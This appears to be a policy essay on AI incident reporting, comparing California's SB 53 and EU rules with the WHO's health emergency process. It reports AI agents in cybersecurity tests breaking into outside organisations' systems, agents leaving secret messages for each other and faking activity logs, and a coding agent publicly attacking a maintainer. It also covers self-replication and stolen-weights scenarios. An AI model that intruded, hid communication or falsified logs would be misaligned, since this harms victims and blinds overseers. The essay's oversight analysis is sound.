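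OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified its testing partner and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It reached only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. The account Anthropic published on 30 July doesn't mention a report to any authority, though the company may have made one.

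The first review also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It says it has notified everyone affected.

Other cases came to light in different ways. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta confirmed an intrusion in August, CNN reported, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. Also in September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

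California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents or the German case either. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

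It is less clear whether the deception trigger applied. METR, which investigated the OpenAI case with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The law expressly excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. The state could perhaps have argued that the trigger applied, though it would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

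The New York and Illinois laws would probably have made no difference even if they had been in force, because their triggers are so similar. The EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all committed to it by the time of these events, although the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August. It is unclear whether the rule covers a break-in at an outside company during a test of an unreleased model. The German website case seems most likely to be covered, because the victim was in the EU.

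Data protection law also gave little protection here. Under EU rules, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data generally has to tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. An organisation that hasn't noticed the breach depends on the developer to tell it, but the reporting section of SB 53 doesn't require developers to inform victims.

A shorter deadline would have gained very little time. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July and published them six days later, well within California's 15 days. A 72-hour rule would have brought a report forward to 27 July. The earliest of the three incidents had already gone unnoticed for about three months. By the standard of the 7-1-7 target, Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents and fairly quick to report them. None of the AI deadlines covers the delay in detection. They all run from discovery or something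 close to it, so a developer that never checks its logs does not trigger them.

### What would make developers report

One remedy is to require reports before harm is certain. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado compare SB 53 and the EU Act with their own criteria for raising an alarm. They point out that a developer whose model weights are stolen is unlikely to see what the thieves do with them, so a rule that requires confirmed harm will usually produce a report too late. They would act at once when weights are stolen, a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, or a developer loses control of a model. They would also issue alerts about near misses that reveal a risk other developers may share. Finally, they want rules for grouping related events, because some harms, such as large-scale manipulation, are visible only as a pattern.

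A reporting trigger can cover near misses and still be narrow enough to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to capture every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. But if the law had required a report whenever a model entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have led to four reports. Other companies might have had more, and the search may have missed some, but an emergency office could handle many times that number.

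Defining an AI incident could still take years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. The US Congress passed a cybersecurity reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

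Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for the developer. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but even then companies may be able to black out what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the information.

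However, too much secrecy would have done harm in July. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had gone public. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report in California, Anthropic might have learned of the problem much later, perhaps from an anonymised summary in 2027. Public health agencies handle a similar conflict by announcing the disease and the place while withholding the patient's name. An AI regulator could quickly warn other developers about what went wrong without naming the company, although people might guess which company it was because there are so few frontier developers.

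Protecting developers from blame might also encourage them to report. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This probably reassures lawyers who worry that a report will look like a confession, but the facts in it could still lead to an investigation. American aviation offers more protection. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. A similar waiver for AI developers would be harder to defend, because it would protect large companies as well as individuals, and their mistakes might injure outsiders who deserve compensation. The waiver could cover only near misses that a developer reports promptly, and leave victims free to sue.

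California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case, which shows why a company might want some protection. Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI limit what outsiders examined. METR and Redwood Research agreed to look only at 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader because it lets employees share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

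Current penalties are unlikely to change developers' behavior much. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of a "large" developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such fine. It is also uncertain who has to comply. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

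California faces some pressure to strengthen SB 53. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California would need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

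If a company stays silent about an incident, officials may find out only from an employee. Whistleblowers have exposed hidden epidemics before. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon in Beijing, told the media that the city had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. Within two weeks the health minister and the city's mayor had lost their posts.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also protects any employee in California who reports a breach of the law. This second protection may not cover employees who report that their company kept quiet about an incident below the reporting threshold, because the company may not have broken any law. Illinois's amended whistleblower law goes further. It doesn't restrict who may receive a disclosure, so METR thinks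 it may protect employees who go to the press.

California legislators also narrowed the group of people the law protects, dropping contractors among others (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by an outside firm, so some of the people best placed to notice the next incident may not have the law's special protection.

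## When an AI incident should become an international emergency

Under AI incident reporting rules, developers report to an authority in one state, one country or the EU. Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should involve other governments. The International Health Regulations have provided such criteria for disease since 2007.

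### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

Every state party to the IHR must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour. When local health workers report something urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it, using a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations.

Smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza always require notification, even for a single case. Officials use four questions to decide whether to report other dangerous diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, and any other event that might concern foreign countries, even if nobody knows the cause.

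1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A deadly outbreak in a remote village could qualify on the first two questions, and a mild but unfamiliar virus in a city with a large airport could qualify on the second and third. Officials don't have to wait for deaths, because they can count an event's potential impact as serious.

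Some governments would rather not report an outbreak, so the WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the state to verify the report, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the state then refuses to work with the WHO and the risk is large, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries. But if a state volunteers information, the WHO generally doesn't share it with other governments until it declares an international emergency.

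The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, after consulting the state where the event is happening. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts before deciding, and the state cannot veto the decision.

The committee also advises on temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. They are not binding, and the WHO cannot penalise a state that ignores them.

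### How fast the alarm came for COVID-19 and Ebola

For COVID-19 the process took about a month. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China to verify them the next day. China replied on 3 January. The Emergency Committee was divided when it first met on 22 and 23 January. The Director-General declared a PHEIC on 30 January, after the committee had met again. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, fewer than 100 of them outside China.

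An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the declaration could have come on 22 January, about a week earlier than it did. A week matters in a fast epidemic, but many governments then wasted several more weeks waiting to see what would happen. Dozens of countries also imposed travel restrictions against the WHO's advice.

The alarm for the 2026 Ebola epidemic came much faster, within two days of Congo's laboratory result, but the virus had already spread unnoticed for two months.

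The declaration also did not bring the epidemic under control. WHO counted 720 deaths in Congo in the three weeks to 17 November, and 452 of them occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still reaching care late or not at all. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the recommendations after the committee's August meeting did at least distinguish between groups of states by the risk they faced. This distinction matters because Congo and a country with no cases need very different advice.

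### The 2024 amendments and their AI equivalents

Criticism of the response to COVID-19 led states to adopt amendments to the IHR on 1 June 2024. The amendments became binding on most states on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the text.

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". After declaring a PHEIC for a communicable disease, the Director-General must decide whether the event also meets four conditions. The first three are that the disease is spreading widely in several countries, exceeding their health systems' capacity, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of each is enough. The event must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. Most of the amended provisions apply to both levels, so the higher one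 seems to be mainly a political signal.

An AI instrument could reserve its higher level for events like an AI system copying itself onto computers in several countries faster than anyone can remove it. The "high risk" wording would be worth keeping, because if governments waited until they could demonstrate wide spread, they might no longer be able to stop the system.

The amendments also require each state to name a National IHR Authority. The focal point mainly passes messages to and from the WHO, while the authority has to coordinate how the government carries out the rules, and states must change their laws if necessary. A focal point alone would be little use for AI, because someone in government would need the power to get information from a developer at short notice and to bring in the police, the cybersecurity agency and, if a pathogen might be involved, the health ministry.

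Several new provisions concern fairness between rich and poor countries. During an emergency, the WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and tests. It must also publish assessments of what countries need, support wider production, and share a manufacturer's technical file with a state that requests it, if the manufacturer agrees. Other states undertake to help, subject to their own laws and "available resources", which allows them to do little.

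The AI equivalent of access to medicines would be access to software patches, detection tools and technical help from the developer. Few countries have a frontier developer, but nearly all have computer networks that an AI system could attack. Sharing these tools would sometimes be riskier than sharing medicines, because attackers could use a tool meant to help defenders find software flaws.

The amendments also set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* says it should use money for countries' basic capacities more efficiently. Health Policy Watch's *WHO head US rejection of international rules on health threats* says it is meant to help raise funds for developing countries, and reports that a new committee of member states will help put the amendments into practice. An AI fund could pay for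 incident teams in countries that have none. A similar committee could revise the list of AI emergencies, which would probably go out of date much faster than a list of diseases.

Amendments to the IHR bind every state that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports. Italy rejected them too. US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio argued that the amendments endangered America's right to set its own health policy, according to 9colonne's *WHO USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*.

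The WHO's Director-General replied that the American objections were based on inaccuracies. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise writes that the amendments give the WHO no new powers. The text of the amendments supports this claim, since the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

One advantage of an opt-out rule for AI is that governments could update the instrument without waiting for every parliament to ratify each change. However, an American rejection would do more damage to an AI alarm than to a health alarm, because many of the leading AI developers are in the United States, while a new virus can emerge almost anywhere. The dispute over the IHR also suggests that even non-binding advice can provoke objections about sovereignty.

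### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues built their proposal partly on Annex 2. They started with 27 possible considerations taken from AI law, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria. Assessors work through these in order, then decide whether to escalate the incident internationally, issue an alert, or discard the incident.

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** Assessors also record how confident they are, and keep doubtful cases under review.
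2. **Is the system in scope?** The proposal excludes no field, including military AI.
3. **Does an immediate trigger apply?** The triggers are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can intervene in, correct or shut down a system. Any one of them means escalation.
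4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** If it shares a root cause with another recent incident, assessors add up the harm. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Assessors choose a category of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, and rate it on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") means escalation.
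6. **Does the incident's spread across borders require international coordination?** If so, it escalates.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** If so, it escalates even if the incident itself is contained.
8. **Was there a near miss that reveals a wider danger?** An alert follows if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

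The immediate triggers work like the short list of diseases that always require notification. They avoid an argument about severity when nobody can yet measure it.

Gomez and Machado compare their criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and identify three kinds of rules that would miss important incidents. The first kind requires confirmed harm, which the developer often cannot see. The second requires each incident to be assessed separately, even though a single deepfake might rate level 2 or 3 while millions of them together could rate 4 or 5. The third uses legal terms that nobody can apply quickly. To decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would first have to work out which obligations those are and what counts as infringing each one.

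Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria by walking ten real incidents through them, along with variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents escalated:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage
- sexualised deepfakes, some of children, made with xAI's Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a Russian influence campaign
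- a Russian effort to plant disinformation in AI training data

Two of the five cases produced alerts. One was an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and the other was a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The researchers discarded the other three: a suspected ricin plot in India, Israeli military targeting systems, and a Canadian school shooting by someone whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not reported to the authorities.

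This first test is useful but weak. The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The two Russian cases overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten incidents involved stolen model weights. The military case also failed on a "scope exclusion", although the criteria are supposed to exclude nothing.

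The severity scale did badly on psychological harm. According to one part of the paper, neither the deepfakes nor the harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, because the scale measures tangible damage, and both escalated only because they crossed borders. But according to another part, the deepfakes met the severity criterion once the researchers added them together.

Criterion 6 creates a different problem because it escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however minor the harm. Read literally, it would treat a chatbot's bad tax advice as an international incident if the advice cost one person in France and another in Japan €50 each. Annex 2 avoids this by requiring at least two yes answers.

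The second question in Annex 2, whether an event is unusual or unexpected, would also have helped. Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion but left it out, then found that their criteria could not distinguish a constant background of harm from a sudden worsening. For example, OpenAI has estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. Under the criteria as written, that could remain an international emergency indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when such harm rises well above an agreed baseline, much as health agencies treat flu, but nobody has agreed on baselines.

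### A stolen model, step by step

Suppose that on 1 March a Californian developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its most capable model to servers abroad. The developer's tests had shown that, without safeguards, the model substantially helps someone make a biological weapon. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer doesn't know who the intruders are, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has been hurt.

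The theft would probably fall outside the actual IHR, since nobody is ill and no pathogen exists yet. But Annex 2 handles it well if its questions are changed to be about AI instead of public health. The potential impact is serious, the event is unexpected, and it has already spread internationally. It is hard to predict whether other countries would restrict trade with the developer, but three yes answers are more than enough to require notification. If officials took the full 48 hours for the assessment and 24 for the notification, other governments could know by about 4 March.

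That assumes the developer told its government on 1 March. The IHR place the duty to notify on states, so an AI version would depend on domestic reporting rules to start the process.

The eight criteria could exclude the theft of a model's weights. If people stole the weights using ordinary hacking tools, AI did not cause the theft, so a strict assessor could answer no to the first criterion and discard the incident before reaching the trigger for stolen weights. Gomez and colleagues clearly want such thefts to be escalated, so they must be counting the model's part in the harm that might follow. It would be safer to put the immediate triggers first or to say explicitly that a stolen model counts.

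If the theft meets the first criterion, it also meets the second and escalates at the third. The developer can answer the question because it knows what the model can do, that someone has copied it, and that the developer cannot confirm containment.

If there had been no related thefts in the previous 30 days, criterion 4 wouldn't apply and the result would be much less certain. The confirmed harm is a commercial loss, perhaps below level 4. Under criterion 6, an assessor has to decide whether harm is still spreading. If the spread of a dangerous capability counts as harm, the incident escalates, because recovering the copies requires action abroad. If only actual injury or damage counts, the assessor moves on to criterion 7, finds no irreversible harm yet, and issues at most an alert under criterion 8.

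A rule that requires confirmed harm works even less well. In California, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Suppose the thieves use the model to make a virus, and people fall ill in August. Doctors would have to recognise that the illness was unusual, a laboratory would have to establish that the virus was engineered, and investigators would have to find its makers and link them to the stolen model. Only then could the developer know that the theft had caused a death. The reporting period would begin at least five months after the theft, and might never begin.

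The EU's Code of Practice avoids that mistake by requiring developers who sign it to report the theft of model weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The European AI Office would learn of the theft by 6 March. The Code does not specify when governments outside the EU, such as Brazil's or India's, should be told.

With an early warning, hosting companies could look for the files and delete them, and companies that synthesise DNA could check orders more strictly. Other developers could search for the same intruders, and health agencies could watch for unusual illness. Most of these steps become less useful once the thieves have made further copies or obtained the materials they need.

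Governments would act faster if they had agreed on such steps beforehand. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long. It recommends ready-made commitments for particular situations, including an attack with AI-enabled biological weapons, but accepts that using them would still depend on political will at the time.

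### False alarms, late alarms and levels of warning

The right threshold depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real emergency, *B* the harm that a timely alarm would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of an alarm if it isn't. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a timely alarm prevents $99 billion of harm, the threshold for declaring an emergency is a 1% chance that the threat is real. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, and the policy would still break even.

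False alarms also make later alarms less effective. In 2009 the WHO declared an emergency over a new strain of H1N1 influenza that turned out milder than many had feared. Governments ended up with unused vaccine, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. If repeated false alarms weakened governments' reactions so much that a timely warning prevented only $9 billion of harm, the threshold in the example would rise to 10%. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about escalating incidents when AI's role is doubtful.

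An AI alarm could also alert criminals to a stolen model worth looking for, or lead governments to block services that a developer's customers depend on. But a false alarm about stolen weights would do little harm if the main response was a confidential request to search servers and check DNA orders.

Late alarms can do far more harm. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Guinea's outbreak became public in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare a PHEIC until August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people. An earlier declaration might have brought money and staff while there were fewer chains of infection to trace.

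Gomez and colleagues favour raising the alarm early when harm may be permanent. They define a number *D*, between 0 and 1, as the share of the change that people cannot reverse. Assessors estimate *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society, initially using the highest value that fits the available evidence. For the stolen model, nobody can be sure of regaining control over every copy, so *D* would be 1 for control and, under their rules, for restoring the technology and restoring society too.

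This caution is sensible when the developer has confirmed a theft. Applied to rumours, it could produce endless alarms, because people can nearly always imagine a permanent catastrophe. The cost formula has the same weakness, because if *B* includes human extinction, even a tiny probability is enough to justify an alarm. Specific, checkable triggers, such as missing weights, are therefore probably a better basis for an alarm than worst-case estimates.

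A single yes-or-no declaration makes these trade-offs harder. In January 2020 the divided Emergency Committee complained that it could only recommend for or against a PHEIC, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. Negotiators of the 2024 amendments discussed an "early action alert" but dropped it. They added a "pandemic emergency" level above the PHEIC, so officials who are worried but unsure still have no formal warning below the PHEIC.

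The alert that Gomez and colleagues propose would fill that gap for AI. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified if assessors thought a similar failure could cause severe harm elsewhere. If a formal alert in July had included a request for every frontier developer to search its test logs, the intrusions by Meta's and Google's models might have been discovered sooner, though the searches would have taken some engineers' time.

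## Emergency plans, drills and the authority to act

An alert helps only if the people who receive it know what to do next. Governments write pandemic plans so that officials can decide that before an outbreak. The plans vary between countries, but most specify the triggers for action, who is in charge and which supplies to keep in reserve, and call for exercises.

### What a pandemic plan contains

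A trigger ties a decision to an event that officials can recognise. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, several European governments had signed "sleeping" contracts with vaccine makers, which came into force when the WHO declared a pandemic. The governments didn't have to bargain over vaccine during the emergency, but the contracts were one reason some of them ended up with unused doses.

Plans need a chain of command because a pandemic affects hospitals, borders, schools and businesses, which usually come under different ministries. In 2016 President Obama's staff wrote a playbook that listed questions for officials to answer and the agencies responsible for each decision. One question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment. If so, officials had to work out what would show that it was running low, and if not, they had to consider releasing more from the national stockpile.

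Stockpiles cover the weeks or months before factories can increase production, and they need constant upkeep. The US distributed most of the N95 masks in its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them, so it had few when COVID-19 arrived.

Exercises show whether the rest of the plan works. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a rehearsal of a flu pandemic with other agencies and 12 states. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and states didn't know how to request equipment. Nobody fixed these problems in time, and COVID-19 exposed much the same ones a few months later.

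### The White House pandemic office

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened in 2023 to keep this kind of work going between emergencies, partly by making sure the government has plans for specific biological threats.

The office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reports that departures in the summer of 2025 had left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefence. The office was therefore almost empty in July 2026, two months into the Ebola emergency, when the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested government records on pandemic planning and on the post of preparedness director. In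 September, Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

Obama's playbook had fared no better. Officials in the first Trump administration were briefed on it in 2017, but it was then "thrown onto a shelf", according to a Politico report that SEJ quotes.

This matters for AI because Wasil used the pandemic office as a model, partly because of its closeness to the President. But a White House office also depends heavily on the President's interest, and this one lost its staff even though Congress had created it by law. An AI office might last longer inside an agency with its own budget and permanent staff, though its warnings would take longer to reach the President. Congress could also require a yearly drill and a public report on which faults the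 government had fixed since the last drill.

### Three American scenarios and the first 48 hours

In a 2024 study, Wasil and colleagues used three scenarios (loss of control, stolen weights and biological weapons) to look for gaps in what the US government could do. They divided the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding.

Detection of dangerous abilities depended too much on formal tests. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to send the government their safety test results, but a company didn't have to report a dangerous ability that a researcher noticed during ordinary development work.

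Escalation could fail even if someone reported the danger. A junior official might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why a model that speeds up AI research is a security threat, since it doesn't look like a weapon.

For the loss-of-control scenario, the study sets out what the government should do within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs:

- halt further development of the dangerous system
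- secure its weights so that nobody can steal or leak them
- bring together AI experts and national security officials

Wasil and colleagues think that over the following weeks and years, the government would probably nationalise the most advanced AI development and seek an agreement with China. They present this part as speculation.

It isn't clear who could legally order the halt. A President might try the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from developers, but using it to stop a company's research would be a much bigger step and would probably be challenged in court. Without a law like the Senate draft of September 2026, officials could spend much of the 48 hours arguing about their powers.

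The other two scenarios leave the government even less to do, because it can't get weights back once they are out. In one, a careful developer pauses work on its model to build better safeguards, and a foreign power steals the weights during the pause, probably with an insider's help. In the other, a company's scientists disagree about whether a model's safeguards will hold. The executives side with the optimists and publish the weights, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The study recommends preventive measures for both scenarios, such as stricter security at developers and government oversight of which weights companies may publish.

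In two of the three scenarios, the emergency plan is mostly prevention, which seems a little too pessimistic about what a response could achieve. After a theft, measures such as deleting the copies that hosting companies can find would reduce the danger without ending it, as contact tracing often does in an epidemic.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that emergency plans contain flowcharts, the most important actions for each situation, and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. One of their models is the US transport department's guidebook for emergency crews, which lets firefighters at an overturned lorry look up the chemical on board and see how far to keep people away. They also recommend regular drills. A drill on a case like the Hugging Face break-in might have shown that a company under attack by an unknown AI agent needs a quick way to reach every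 major developer.

### China's four phases

China has a general emergency system into which AI could fit. The country built it up after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. China's cybersecurity standards committee used the same phases in its 2025 guidelines for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues suggest what developers and authorities could do in each phase:

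- **Prevention and preparedness:** set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, share information about threats, and open direct channels between developers and the government.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, and have computing providers look for AI systems that are copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** fix the fault where possible, restrict access to the dangerous model, and inform the authorities or the public.
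- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigate without assigning blame, revise the safeguards, and rehearse past incidents and near misses.

Their main proposal, which covers the first two phases, is for China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to adopting specified safeguards once its models cross stated capability thresholds. Such a policy works as a trigger, much like the sleeping vaccine contracts. The developer decides how it will handle a model that can help make a biological weapon before it has such a model, when the decision is easier.

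China could add this requirement to an existing procedure. A company generally has to register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. A national standard lists 31 risks for the company to test, most of them related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Under the proposal, the company would also have to file a safety policy with several thresholds above its current model's abilities and have the model tested for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. The standards committee's draft of February 2024 already mentioned self-replicating AI, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

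Because the check comes before public release, it would miss a model that a company uses only internally. The loss-of-control scenario in the American study begins with such a model. A rule based on the computing power used in training could cover these models, as California's does.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Safety policies work best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and they depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word. Companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety policies, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories counted in the study, had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing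 that one company couldn't solve the problem alone. A legal requirement would help address that concern because it would bind competitors too.

### A registry of if-then plans

Even if every company had a good plan, the plans might not fit together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find the mismatches in advance.

An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of scenarios. In one example, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. Each plan would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the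 plans, point out gaps and duplication, and suggest changes. It could publish the scenarios while restricting access to the plans.

The stolen-model example from the previous section shows how this might help. Suppose the developer's plan says that cloud companies will delete any copies of the weights within an hour, but the largest cloud company's plan says that it deletes customers' files only after a court order. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but the two don't work together. If both plans were in a registry, someone would probably notice the conflict before an emergency, and the government could arrange for a judge to be on call.

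Mengesha suggests several ways to make companies take the exercise seriously. Those with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or preference for government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the trigger it had chosen was met. The bond is appealing because empty promises would cost the company money. But the company often holds the only evidence that the trigger was met, so the bond could give it a reason to hide that evidence or to choose a trigger it would almost never reach.

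The case for the registry rests partly on experiments with climate games, in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know exactly how much is enough, cooperation collapses. Mengesha argues that AI companies have a similar problem, because they disagree about where the danger lies and can't see how others would respond. With a registry, companies would know each other's plans, but they still wouldn't know which level of capability is dangerous, and uncertainty about the threshold was the main difficulty in the games.

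A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis. Mengesha warns that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that officials might feel safer than they are. The exercises are probably the best protection against both. If a company's plan promises a response within an hour and nobody answers the phone during an exercise, the company has to explain why in front of other companies.

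### Crisis powers agreed in advance

The registry could start in one country. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, focus more on international rules, which they think are close to impossible at present. The United States has little reason to bind its own companies, China won't let outsiders inspect its models, and smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it. A serious crisis could briefly change these positions. The report therefore recommends preparing the rules now, so that governments don't have to improvise when the chance comes.

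At home, governments would define in law the triggers that let officials demand data from companies, temporarily restrict AI systems and contact other governments through agreed channels. Courts would limit these powers, and the government would have to be open about how it used them. These limits deserve as much attention as the powers. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic without setting an end date, which critics in Hungary and abroad saw as a threat to democracy. To avoid this, an AI emergency law could expire after a few weeks unless parliament renewed it.

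The report also recommends giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, alongside their research. The institutes already have technical staff, contacts in other countries and some access to companies' models. Teams from several allied institutes could help a country that lacks its own experts, much as the WHO sends specialists to outbreaks.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, as a precedent for preparing international agreements in advance. The draft existed for years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down the gases. An AI agreement would come in separate parts, so that governments could adopt the part that suited the crisis.

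The evidence comes mainly from three earlier crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments brought in new banking rules fairly quickly. All the major economies had suffered, the cause was well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led to reforms in Britain but few international ones. COVID-19 is the cautionary example, because governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and countries competed for vaccines.

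States amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 in response to the pandemic, although it took them more than four years. Wilkinson and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international machinery. Three cases are also too few to show how often crises lead to good rules.

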